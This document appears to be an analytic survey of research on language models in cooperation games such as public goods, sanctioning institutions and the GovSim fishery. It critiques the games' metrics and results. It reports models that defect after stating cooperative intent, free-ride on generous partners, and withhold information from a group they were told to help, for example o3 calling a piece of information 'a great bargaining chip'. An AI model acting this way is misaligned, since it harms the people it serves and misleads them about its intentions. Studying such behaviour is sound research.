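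The separate scores only partly reveal a player's motive. A reasoning score of 97 means the judge found the explanations well developed, but a plan to betray someone can also be well developed. Mismatches between a player's stated reasoning and its moves are more useful evidence, such as when it says it intends to cooperate and then defects. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the move, and say they measure only the quality and consistency of stated reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the players, assigned the reasoning scores. The researchers tried other judges and compared the scores with human judgements, and they consider the results encouraging but not conclusive.

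Payne and Alloui-Cros offer some evidence that the explanations do influence the moves. In a sample of Gemini's explanations from the 75% tournament, only one that mentioned the time horizon ended in cooperation, and in that one Gemini had calculated an expected match length of four rounds instead of about 1.3. In another match, GPT-4o mini wrote that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated again. In both cases the move fits the mistaken explanation better than the facts. Both mistakes raised a model's cooperation rate, but two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

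## Public goods games: what each player contributes and what the group earns

A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a whole group. Each of $N$ players receives an endowment $e$ and decides how much of it, $c_i$, to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor $\alpha$ and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Player $i$ earns

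$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

Each contributed point returns $\alpha/N$ points to the contributor and $\alpha$ points to the group as a whole. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1 but less than $N$, each contribution leaves the contributor with fewer points and the group with more, so the game is a social dilemma.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests language models on a public goods game in which four players have 100 points each. Each player contributes either everything or nothing, and the pool doubles.

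| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |

A free-rider always finishes 100 points ahead of the contributors in its own group. A player who switches from contributing to free-riding gains 50 points and lowers each of the other three players' earnings by 50. But a free-rider with only one contributor in its group earns 150 points, less than each player earns when all four contribute.

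The group earns 400 points plus 100 for each contributor, so groups rank in the same order by contribution rate and by collective return, but individual players can rank in opposite orders by how much they contribute and how much they earn.

### Models with and without reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Li and Shirado compared five of them with non-reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Each model played 100 single-round trials of several games. The table shows how often each model cooperated in two of those games.

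| Models (without / with reasoning) | Public goods, without | Public goods, with | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% | 93% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B / with extended thinking | 64% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

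The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair. It also gave away less in the dictator game, where the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. In the public goods game, reasoning lowered Gemini's contribution rate by 98 percentage points but Claude's by only 6. Claude with extended thinking still contributed four times as often as DeepSeek-V3 did without reasoning.

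The models in some of these pairs may differ in more than reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and Li and Shirado have to assume that they have similar training data and foundations. The Claude and Qwen comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better because each uses one model with extended thinking switched off and on.

Another experiment varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell by roughly 60% from the original 96%. With 15 steps, the rate was 33%. Showing GPT-4o its first answer and asking it to reconsider lowered the rate by 57.7%. These results are the best evidence that deliberation itself reduces contributions, although the number of steps measures the length of the model's reasoning, not its quality.

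Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In one game, a player took points from another, gaining 30 while the victim lost 50. The model could then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Qwen also punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts, but those of DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more. Reasoning therefore affected punishment less consistently than it affected giving.

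### Mixed groups

The same contribution rates imply very different earnings depending on who else is playing. Suppose a model contributes with probability $p$ and each of its three co-players with probability $q$. Its expected earnings are

$$100 - 50p + 150q$$

With the same co-players, o1 earns 38 points more than GPT-4o on average because it contributes less often. The ranking reverses if copies of one model fill all four seats. Then $q$ equals $p$, and each copy earns $100 + 100p$ points on average, which is 196 for GPT-4o and 120 for o1.

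Li and Shirado tested this with groups of four models, of which zero to four were copies of o1 and the rest were GPT-4o. They ran 100 ten-round games for each mix. An earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-4o initially contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. The table shows the expected first-round earnings calculated from these two rates.

| Group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Group total |
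|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 780 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 480 |

o1 starts out ahead of GPT-4o in every mixed group. A single copy of o1 in a group earns the most of any player in the table. When a group has two copies of o1, each earns the same as a member of the all-GPT-4o group, and when it has three or four, each earns less than that.

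Li and Shirado found that o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, at least in the early rounds, but that groups earned less the more copies of o1 they contained. This means o1 would rank higher on a benchmark that compared players within each group, while GPT-4o would score higher on one that added up the group's earnings. Within mixed groups, o1's advantage shrank as play went on. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, while o1 contributed slightly more. In the evenly mixed groups, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

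The gap between groups also depends on whether earnings include the endowments. Li and Shirado report an average of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures can't include the endowments, because four players who never contributed would keep 4,000 points over ten rounds. They are consistent with counting only the gains on top of the endowments, and those gains can't exceed 4,000. By that measure, the GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as the o1 groups. With the endowments included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups earned 67% more.

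### Groups that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people could choose whether to play under a system of rewards and punishments. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions and contributes up to 20 tokens to its pool. The game multiplies each pool by 1.6 and divides it among that institution's members.

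Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 additional tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away. Members of the other institution can't reward or punish each other. Agents see what others did in recent rounds, but they can't talk, and their labels change every round so that they can't track a particular agent.

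Punishment creates a second dilemma, since each agent would prefer that someone else pay for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns of behaviour:

- DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B became increasingly cooperative.
- The reasoning model o1-mini increasingly defected. It left the sanctioning institution, and its contributions eventually collapsed to zero.
- OpenAI's o3-mini, set to low or medium reasoning effort, kept contributing about the same amount whatever happened.
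- OpenAI's o1-preview, and o3-mini at high effort, swung between cooperating and defecting.

The evidence for the last pattern is thin because the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, compared with five for the other models. The description of reasoning models as free-riders in the paper's subtitle best fits o1-mini, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while o3-mini at medium effort never contributed that little.

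Contributions alone do not determine earnings in this game. An agent that contributes nothing and spends nothing keeps 40 tokens per round. Each contributed token grows by 0.6 tokens for the group, and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Punishment destroys four tokens, one that the punisher spends and three that the target loses. If agents contribute $\bar{c}$ tokens on average and each spends an average of $q$ on punishment, average earnings per round are

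$$40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4q$$

The table compares reported earnings with what the contributions would have produced without punishment. Under the game's rules, the difference, shown in the last column, is the earnings lost to punishment.

| Model | Reasoning | Contribution | Earnings per round | Earnings without punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.71 | 46.83 | 51.2 | 4.4 |
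| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.88 | 41.40 | 48.9 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.34 | 45.71 | 48.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.71 | 48.07 | 48.2 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.57 | 36.95 | 47.5 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.07 | 41.47 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.28 | 43.71 | 45.6 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.24 | 43.49 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.39 | 39.83 | 43.2 | 3.4 |

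All four models without reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models, but the models rank differently by earnings. Llama contributed the most, slightly more than the people in the original experiment (18.3 tokens). GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer per round than Llama but earned the most because it hardly punished anyone. The gap between these two is small compared with the variation between Llama's runs. GPT-4o mini contributed far more than o1-preview or low-effort o3-mini but earned less than either, contrary to the researchers' statement that models without reasoning consistently had higher payoffs.

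High-effort o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if no agent had ever contributed or punished, which its contribution rate of 63% does not show. Punishment can earn back the tokens spent on it if it deters free-riding. People in the original experiment used punishment more than rewards, but the models all preferred rewards.

Since each group consisted of copies of one model, the average individual return is the collective return divided by seven. The experiment can't show whether a reasoning model would profit from playing with more generous models, as o1 did in the mixed groups.

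### Reasoning or instructions?

Neither experiment told the models to maximise their own payoff. Li and Shirado's prompts describe the rules and add that everything else, including "preferable strategies", is uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. An explicit instruction to be selfish therefore can't have caused the drop in contributions. Their prompts did contain weaker cues, such as each agent's cumulative payoff and, in the sample history, its rank.

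The reasoning models often adopted the selfish goal on their own. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But explanations from models that contributed generously also cited maximising payoffs. GPT-4o, used as a classifier, found that motive in 84.5% of the increasingly cooperative models' explanations for their contributions. It found a cooperative argument in 91.5% of them, compared with 28.1% of o1-mini's.

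Some of the generosity may come from misjudging the incentives. Llama's stated reasons for a full contribution included increasing its own payoff. But with seven agents in one institution, each contributed token returns only $1.6/7$, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Llama could gain only if its contribution led others to reward it more or punish it less, a possibility also included in its explanation. A high contribution rate can therefore reflect goodwill, a reasonable expectation of rewards, or a mistake about the rules.

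Giving models an explicit selfish goal does seem to matter. Tewolde and colleagues gave models such a goal and found that recent ones consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time under Li and Shirado's neutral prompt. The two studies also used different games and mostly different models, so the instruction may not explain the whole contrast.

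Other results suggest that more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.28 to 12.57 tokens while its earnings fell, though the high setting was run only once. Cooperation can also fall sharply without explicit reasoning. In one of the four social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25.3% with a history length of 80, both with reasoning off. Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time at every length. The evidence supports the narrower claim that adding reasoning lowered contributions in one-shot games with neutral prompts, by amounts that depended heavily on the model.

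### When helping costs nothing

A model gains by keeping its endowment in a public goods game. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, described earlier, several models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it and had been instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time and found that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were mainly unwilling to cooperate rather than unable. GPT-5-mini, whose results resemble those of the other two, achieved 18.6% of the possible output when software made the requests and 95.3% when software answered them.

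Yadav and colleagues then searched the agents' private reasoning for a list of phrases about refusing to share or gaining leverage, which they treated as signs of withholding. They also tried three changes to the game. One paid agents a bonus, worth a tenth of a completed task, for each piece they shared. Another told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. The last hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, public messages and its own past reasoning.

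| Model | Private thoughts about withholding | Change in output: bonus | Explicit steps | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | +190.7% | +82.6% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | +74.5% | +99.3% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | +19.6% | +25.3% | +29.4% |

The results for o3 fit well with an unwillingness to share information. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. A small payment for sharing nearly tripled its output, but only to 100 tasks, compared with 204 under perfect play.

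GPT-5-mini is harder to classify because explicit steps helped it more than the bonus did. Those steps include sending what others request, so they could have helped either by overcoming reluctance or by clarifying how to maximise the group's revenue. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weak. The model almost never wrote about withholding, and the bonus helped it less than either of the other changes. The main evidence of unwillingness is its low output when software made the requests, which, as noted earlier, may have another explanation.

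The study's title asks whether more capable models are less cooperative, and its data show no such trend. Across the eight models, group output had a correlation of 0.16 with general capability, measured by ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. With so few models, a correlation that small does not rule out a real relationship in either direction.

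## Shared resources: whether the commons survives

In a common-pool resource game, players decide how much to take from a shared pool, rather than how much to put in, as in a public goods game. The resource, such as a stock of fish, grows back from whatever the players leave, so a group that takes too much can destroy it. Researchers can therefore score a group by whether the resource lasts to the end of the game. The main benchmark of this kind for language models is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

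### How GovSim works

Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake can hold 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch. If the agents together ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, to those who still want more.
2. A moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it.
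3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

A run lasts at most 12 months. The prompt instructs each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". Two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

If the stock is $h(t)$, the most that the group can take without shrinking it is

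$$f(t) = \max\{x : 2(h(t) - x) \geq h(t)\}$$

which is half the stock. For a full lake this is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Suppose that four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 11. That leaves 49 tons, which grow to 98. To refill the lake the month after, the group must again leave 50 tons, so it can catch only 48. The extra ton has cost the group two. If all five share that loss equally, the greedy agent is 0.6 tons ahead and each of the others is 0.4 tons behind.

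GovSim has six measures. Survival time $m$ is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons, and the survival rate $q$ is the share of runs that reach month 12:

$$m = \max\{t : h(t) > 5\} \qquad q = \frac{\text{runs with } m = 12}{\text{all runs}}$$

Total gain $R_i$ is an agent's individual return, here its whole catch. Efficiency $u$ compares the group's catch with 12 months at the initial sustainable limit, or 600 tons:

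$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\ 600 - \sum_i R_i\right)}{600}$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' gains. Over-usage $o$ is the share of harvests that exceed the sustainable limit. In the paper, its formula is

$$o = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}[r_{i,t} > f(t)]}{5m}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s catch in month $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

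The table shows scores for five imaginary groups. Its last column counts harvests above an equal share of the limit (10 tons when the lake is full). This differs from the printed formula for reasons explained below.

| Behaviour | Months survived | Group's catch | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 every month | 12 | 600 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone takes 5 every month | 12 | 300 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
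| One takes 30 and four take 5 every month | 12 | 600 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone takes 20 in month one | 1 | 100 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Two take 50 in month one, three take nothing | 1 | 100 | 16.7% | 40% | 40% |

The first three groups have the same survival rate, although the second earns only half its possible income and one agent in the third takes 60% of the catch. A group that never fished would also have that survival rate. The fourth group destroys the lake at once but has a perfect equality score. It scores worse on over-usage than the fifth group, which does as much damage, because the measure counts greedy harvests regardless of their size.

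### The original results

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in 2024, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. The table shows seven of those models. Gain is the average per agent, out of a possible 120.

| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 91.4% | 21.0% |
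| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 93.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 91.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 57.3% | 20.0% |

GPT-4o had the best score on every measure, but second place depends on the measure. Claude 3 Opus survived more often than GPT-4-turbo, while GPT-4-turbo caught more fish and overused the resource less. None of the differences between these two models is reliable. Claude 3 Opus survived in seven of 15 runs and GPT-4-turbo in six, and the 95% confidence intervals for their catches are both about ±22 tons.

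The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. These are the numbers of surviving runs out of five:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |

A benchmark with only the fishery would have ranked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o joint first, while one with only the pasture would have ranked Claude 3 Opus first and GPT-4-turbo last of the three models. The incentives are the same in all three scenarios, so a general willingness to cooperate can't explain why the rankings differ. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity there, but two in the other scenarios, such as grass and sheep in the pasture.

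Silverio et al. (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that recent small open models can also sustain the resource, particularly a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The earlier paper's conclusion that only the most powerful models can do so is now out of date.

### Equal survival, unequal catches

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with three runs per model and added newer models. Each model tested in both studies passed or failed as it had in the original.

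| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 12 | 120.0 | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 12 | 119.4 | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 12 | 71.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are tied on survival, but GPT-4o caught 41% less. Its agents each took about 6 tons a month when they could have taken 10. The original study found a similar gap in the fishery, 71.4 tons for GPT-4o against 108.8 for GPT-4-turbo, so the difference is probably not due to chance in three runs. Survival rate doesn't reflect this gap because it measures only whether a group stays above a threshold for 12 months, not how well the group uses the resource.

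GPT-4o-mini's agents each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake, yet their equality score is perfect. The score is little evidence of fairness here, because the agents were copies of one model with almost identical prompts, and the benchmark sets the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Five copies are likely to choose the same number even if fairness plays no part in the choice.

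### A problem with over-usage

Curvo and colleagues report 100% over-usage for GPT-4o-mini, but the formula as printed gives 0%. It compares a single agent's harvest with $f(t)$, the limit for the whole group, and each agent took 20 tons when the limit was 50. The reported figure makes sense if the comparison is with an equal share of the limit, 10 tons. Some of the original prompts also use $f(t)$ this way, giving its value as 10 units per agent.

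The original paper also seems to have divided by more than the number of harvests when calculating over-usage, perhaps because it counted messages too. Claude 3 Haiku's fishery runs all collapsed in month one, with five harvests each, so over-usage in any run should be a multiple of 20%. The paper reports 35.71%, or 5/14, with no variation between runs. In the pollution scenario, it reports 14.29%, or 2/14, for Llama-3-8B. That model's equality score of 42.9% fits two agents taking 48 or 49 units each and the other three taking one each, which should give an over-usage of 40%.

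In the main table, Llama-3-8B's runs always collapsed in the first month, yet its over-usage score (20.0%) is lower than that of Qwen-110B (47.0%), whose runs lasted four times as long. Part of the reason may be that a few Llama agents took nearly everything, which counts as only a few greedy harvests, but much of the gap could come from the score's denominator. In the reproduction, Llama-3-8B's over-usage in the fishery was 86.7%, compared with 21.4% in the original.

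### Talking, hints and arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had kept the resource from collapsing in more than 10% of runs. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, and they conclude that communication is critical to sustaining the resource. But average survival time fell by only one month and gain by 4 tons, and neither change was statistically significant. For GPT-4o, the effect depended heavily on the scenario and the measure.

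| Scenario | Months survived, with / without discussion | Over-usage, with / without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 12.0 / 12.0 | 0.4% / 31.7% |
| Pasture | 6.6 / 4.0 | 24.6% / 57.7% |
| Pollution | 9.2 / 2.4 | 7.6% / 54.0% |

In the fishery, survival time was no shorter without discussion for any of the four models, and it was longer for two. But in the pasture, Claude 3 Opus's survival time fell from 10.2 months with discussion to 2.3 months without it.

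The rise in over-usage without discussion may be partly an artefact of counting messages in the score's denominator. The scores from runs without discussion are the fractions one would expect (31.67% is exactly 95 of the 300 harvests in GPT-4o's five fishery runs), and the odd fractions appear in the runs with discussion. If messages did inflate the denominator in those runs, removing discussion would raise the over-usage score even if no agent changed its catch. This effect is far too small to explain GPT-4o's jump from 0.4% to 31.7%, but it makes the average rise of 22 points hard to trust.

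Giving each agent a one-sentence hint had a clearer effect. The hint is that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. It is based on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" Across the models, the hint added an average of 4 months of survival and 29 tons of gain. In the reproduction, it moved GPT-4o-mini from the worst possible result to the best, with 12 months of survival and 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o already survived without the hint, but its gain rose from 71.3 tons to 115.9 with it.

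The hint contains both a moral idea and a number that solves the game. Silverio et al. find that the improvement comes mainly from the number, and that prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently do better than abstract ethical ones. GPT-4o's result fits this explanation. An agent that is already fishing too little has no reason to fish more after a moral appeal to restraint, but it does after learning that 10 tons is safe.

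Survival and gain can also rank models differently after the hint. In the original runs with the hint, the fishery survived all five times with Llama-3-70B and only three times with Qwen-72B, yet Qwen's agents caught more on average over the 12 months, 86.3 tons against 78.7.

Piatti and colleagues also gave every model four short tests of 150 problems each to see which skills correlate with survival. The table shows how much of the variation in survival time the scores on each test account for.

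| Test | Share of variation ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock from everyone's catch | 0.69 |
| Choose a catch, without talking to anyone | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable catch, told that everyone takes the same | 0.76 |
| Calculate the sustainable catch, without being told this | 0.82 |

The highest figure is the least informative, because the test behind it is nearly the same as the first move of the game. A model that names an unsustainable catch in the test will probably choose one in month one and deplete the lake. The calculation tests are better evidence that skill matters, but Llama-3-70B shows that skill isn't enough. In the fishery version, it calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time when told that everyone takes the same amount, and 76% of the time when not told. When asked to choose a catch, it chose a sustainable one only 4% of the time, and without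 the hint its fishery always collapsed in month one. Llama could do the calculation but didn't use it unless the prompt brought it up, so a low survival rate can come from failing to consider the consequences rather than from selfishness or an inability to calculate them.

### Greedy newcomers and mixed groups

All the results so far come from self-play. In one variation, Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o play for three months, then added a fifth agent prompted to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. Averaged over the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, gain from 66.0 to 34.8 and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. In the fishery, equality fell from 98% to 86%, but the survival rate did not change because every run still survived. In at least one run, the newcomer started with a large catch and reduced it after the others objected.

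Curvo and colleagues mixed models that manage the fishery well with GPT-4o-mini, which empties it when playing with copies of itself.

| Group | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 | 32.3 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 | 24.0 |
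| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 | 23.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo performed almost identically in self-play, with 119.4 and 120 tons. With one greedy partner, the DeepSeek group lasted every time and the GPT-4-turbo group never did. There were only three runs per group, but the contrast illustrates a difference that self-play can't show, because a group of perfect cooperators never has to recover from anyone's mistake.

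In one published conversation, discussion with the DeepSeek group made GPT-4o-mini more cooperative, but the limit they agreed on was too high. GPT-4o-mini had taken 20 tons in the first month and the others 10 each, which left 40 tons to grow to 80. One DeepSeek agent then proposed a limit of 10 tons each, reasoning that this would leave 50 tons to double to 100. That would have been right for a full lake, but with 80 tons the sustainable catch was 8 tons each. GPT-4o-mini accepted the limit and halved its catch. One DeepSeek agent caught only 6 tons, so the group took 46 in total, 6 more than was sustainable.

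*Social Priors* (2026) tests the same question with more control over the agent that differs from the others. It fills four seats with a reference model and the fifth with a version trained to be prosocial or antisocial, with 15 runs for each type.

### The same game with trash

Curvo and colleagues also created an inverted version of the fishery, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the original. Trash accumulates in a house, and each of five housemates decides how much to take out, which requires time and effort. The house becomes unliveable if the trash reaches 100 units.

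Of the 11 models tested in both games, only three survived every run of the fishery, while eight, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, survived every run of the trash game. Llama-2-7B survived a third of its trash-game runs and lasted 11 months on average. The other two models, Mistral-7B and the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, did badly in that game. The Qwen agents collapsed immediately, with an equality score of 100%.

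Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also note that agents in the trash game discussed taking turns, as people often do with chores, but agents in the fishery never did. A simpler possibility is that the model tends to name large numbers. Cooperating means naming a small number in the fishery and a large one in the trash game, so such a model will fail the first and pass the second even if its attitude to the group is the same in both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the survival rate in one version is a poor guide to the survival rate in the other.

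### Other definitions of survival

Later researchers have kept the fishery but changed what counts as success. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), "survival" is the average number of rounds survived as a percentage of 12. A model whose fishery always collapsed after six rounds would score 50% on this measure and 0% on GovSim's survival rate. "Total gain" is the sum for the whole group, with a sustainable maximum of 600 instead of 120. The experiment also removes the discussion and the universalization hint, so its scores aren't comparable with GovSim's even where the metrics have the same name.

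*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines the GovSim measures into one weighted score that emphasises survival time, survival rate and low over-usage. The paper uses this score to test whether agents manage the lake better when their prompts describe good relations among them, such as mutual trust. With three agents, groups with entirely positive relations generally scored higher than groups with entirely negative ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was above zero in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, positive relations raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others.

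A composite score of this kind makes comparisons easier, but it can hide the differences described above. One such score could average survival time, survival rate, gain, equality and the absence of over-usage, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Using the reproduction's figures, GPT-4-turbo would score 100 and GPT-4o 91.6, although GPT-4o's agents earned 41% less. GPT-4o-mini would score 25, with 20 of those points coming from equality, because its agents took equal shares while depleting the lake. Giving more weight to survival and less to gain would bring GPT-4o's score even closer to GPT-4-turbo's.

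In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) asks whether the fishermen survive as well as the fish. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, each agent needs 7 tons per round. An agent that falls short must use its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently. In some runs, the agents can also propose laws, written as short Python programs. The software tests each proposal and the agents vote on it. Laws can limit catches, move money between agents or exile a member.

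Rehm reports two survival rates. One requires only that the game reach round 12 with at least one agent left. The stricter one also requires that nobody has starved. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a group can pass the stricter test after expelling some of its members. The table covers a lake that can feed everyone and one that shrinks until its sustainable catch is 28 tons, when the five agents need 35. Each row combines 40 runs, five for each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

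| Lake and rules | At least one agent left | Nobody starved | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough fish, no laws | 72.5% | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Enough fish, laws | 85.0% | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Too few fish, no laws | 20.0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Too few fish, laws | 25.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Too few fish, laws and extended reasoning | 37.5% | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Too few fish, laws and a reserve of 100 units | 32.5% | 27.5% | 1.40 |

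Without laws, a fifth of the groups on the good lake reached the end but had at least one member starve along the way. Laws seemed to help there, but the evidence is weak because the improvement in the stricter rate is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.211$).

The last two rows both show 11 successes out of 40 on the stricter test. Every success with extended reasoning involved removing members, whereas in 10 of the 11 successes with a reserve, the agents voted to share it out and all five survived. If success required all five agents to remain at the end, the reserve would score 25% and extended reasoning 0%.

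Agents without these aids often drafted laws that would have saved the group by exiling someone, but voted them down. When Rehm replayed one such law on controlled ballots, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the person it would remove, and 55% of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A group's survival in this game therefore depends partly on what the software shows voters.

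### Scoring against the best possible outcome

Survival and over-usage measure only the harm from taking too much, but groups can also fail by leaving a resource idle. In one experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting. One facility could complete six of them, and the other could complete two. In all 24 runs in which the agents could see a record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger facility. The agents had the same information and so tended to make the same choice, much as GPT-4o-mini's five fishermen did. Their choice left a quarter of the total capacity unused, without causing overuse or collapse.

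A score that compares the result with the best possible one counts both kinds of failure. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, use scores of this kind in more realistic settings. Several people share a resource, and each has an agent working only for them. The researchers compare this team with a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments, with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6:

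- Researchers share a budget for AI computation that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the optimum.
- Programmers want their fixes merged into shared code before a deadline, and not all can be. The score is the value of the merged fixes, also as a percentage of the optimum.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. An attempt succeeds if the patient gets one in time and the person whose slot they took gets another.
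- Friends place a group order or booking. The score is how often the result respects one person's special request.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator / team | Sonnet 5, coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
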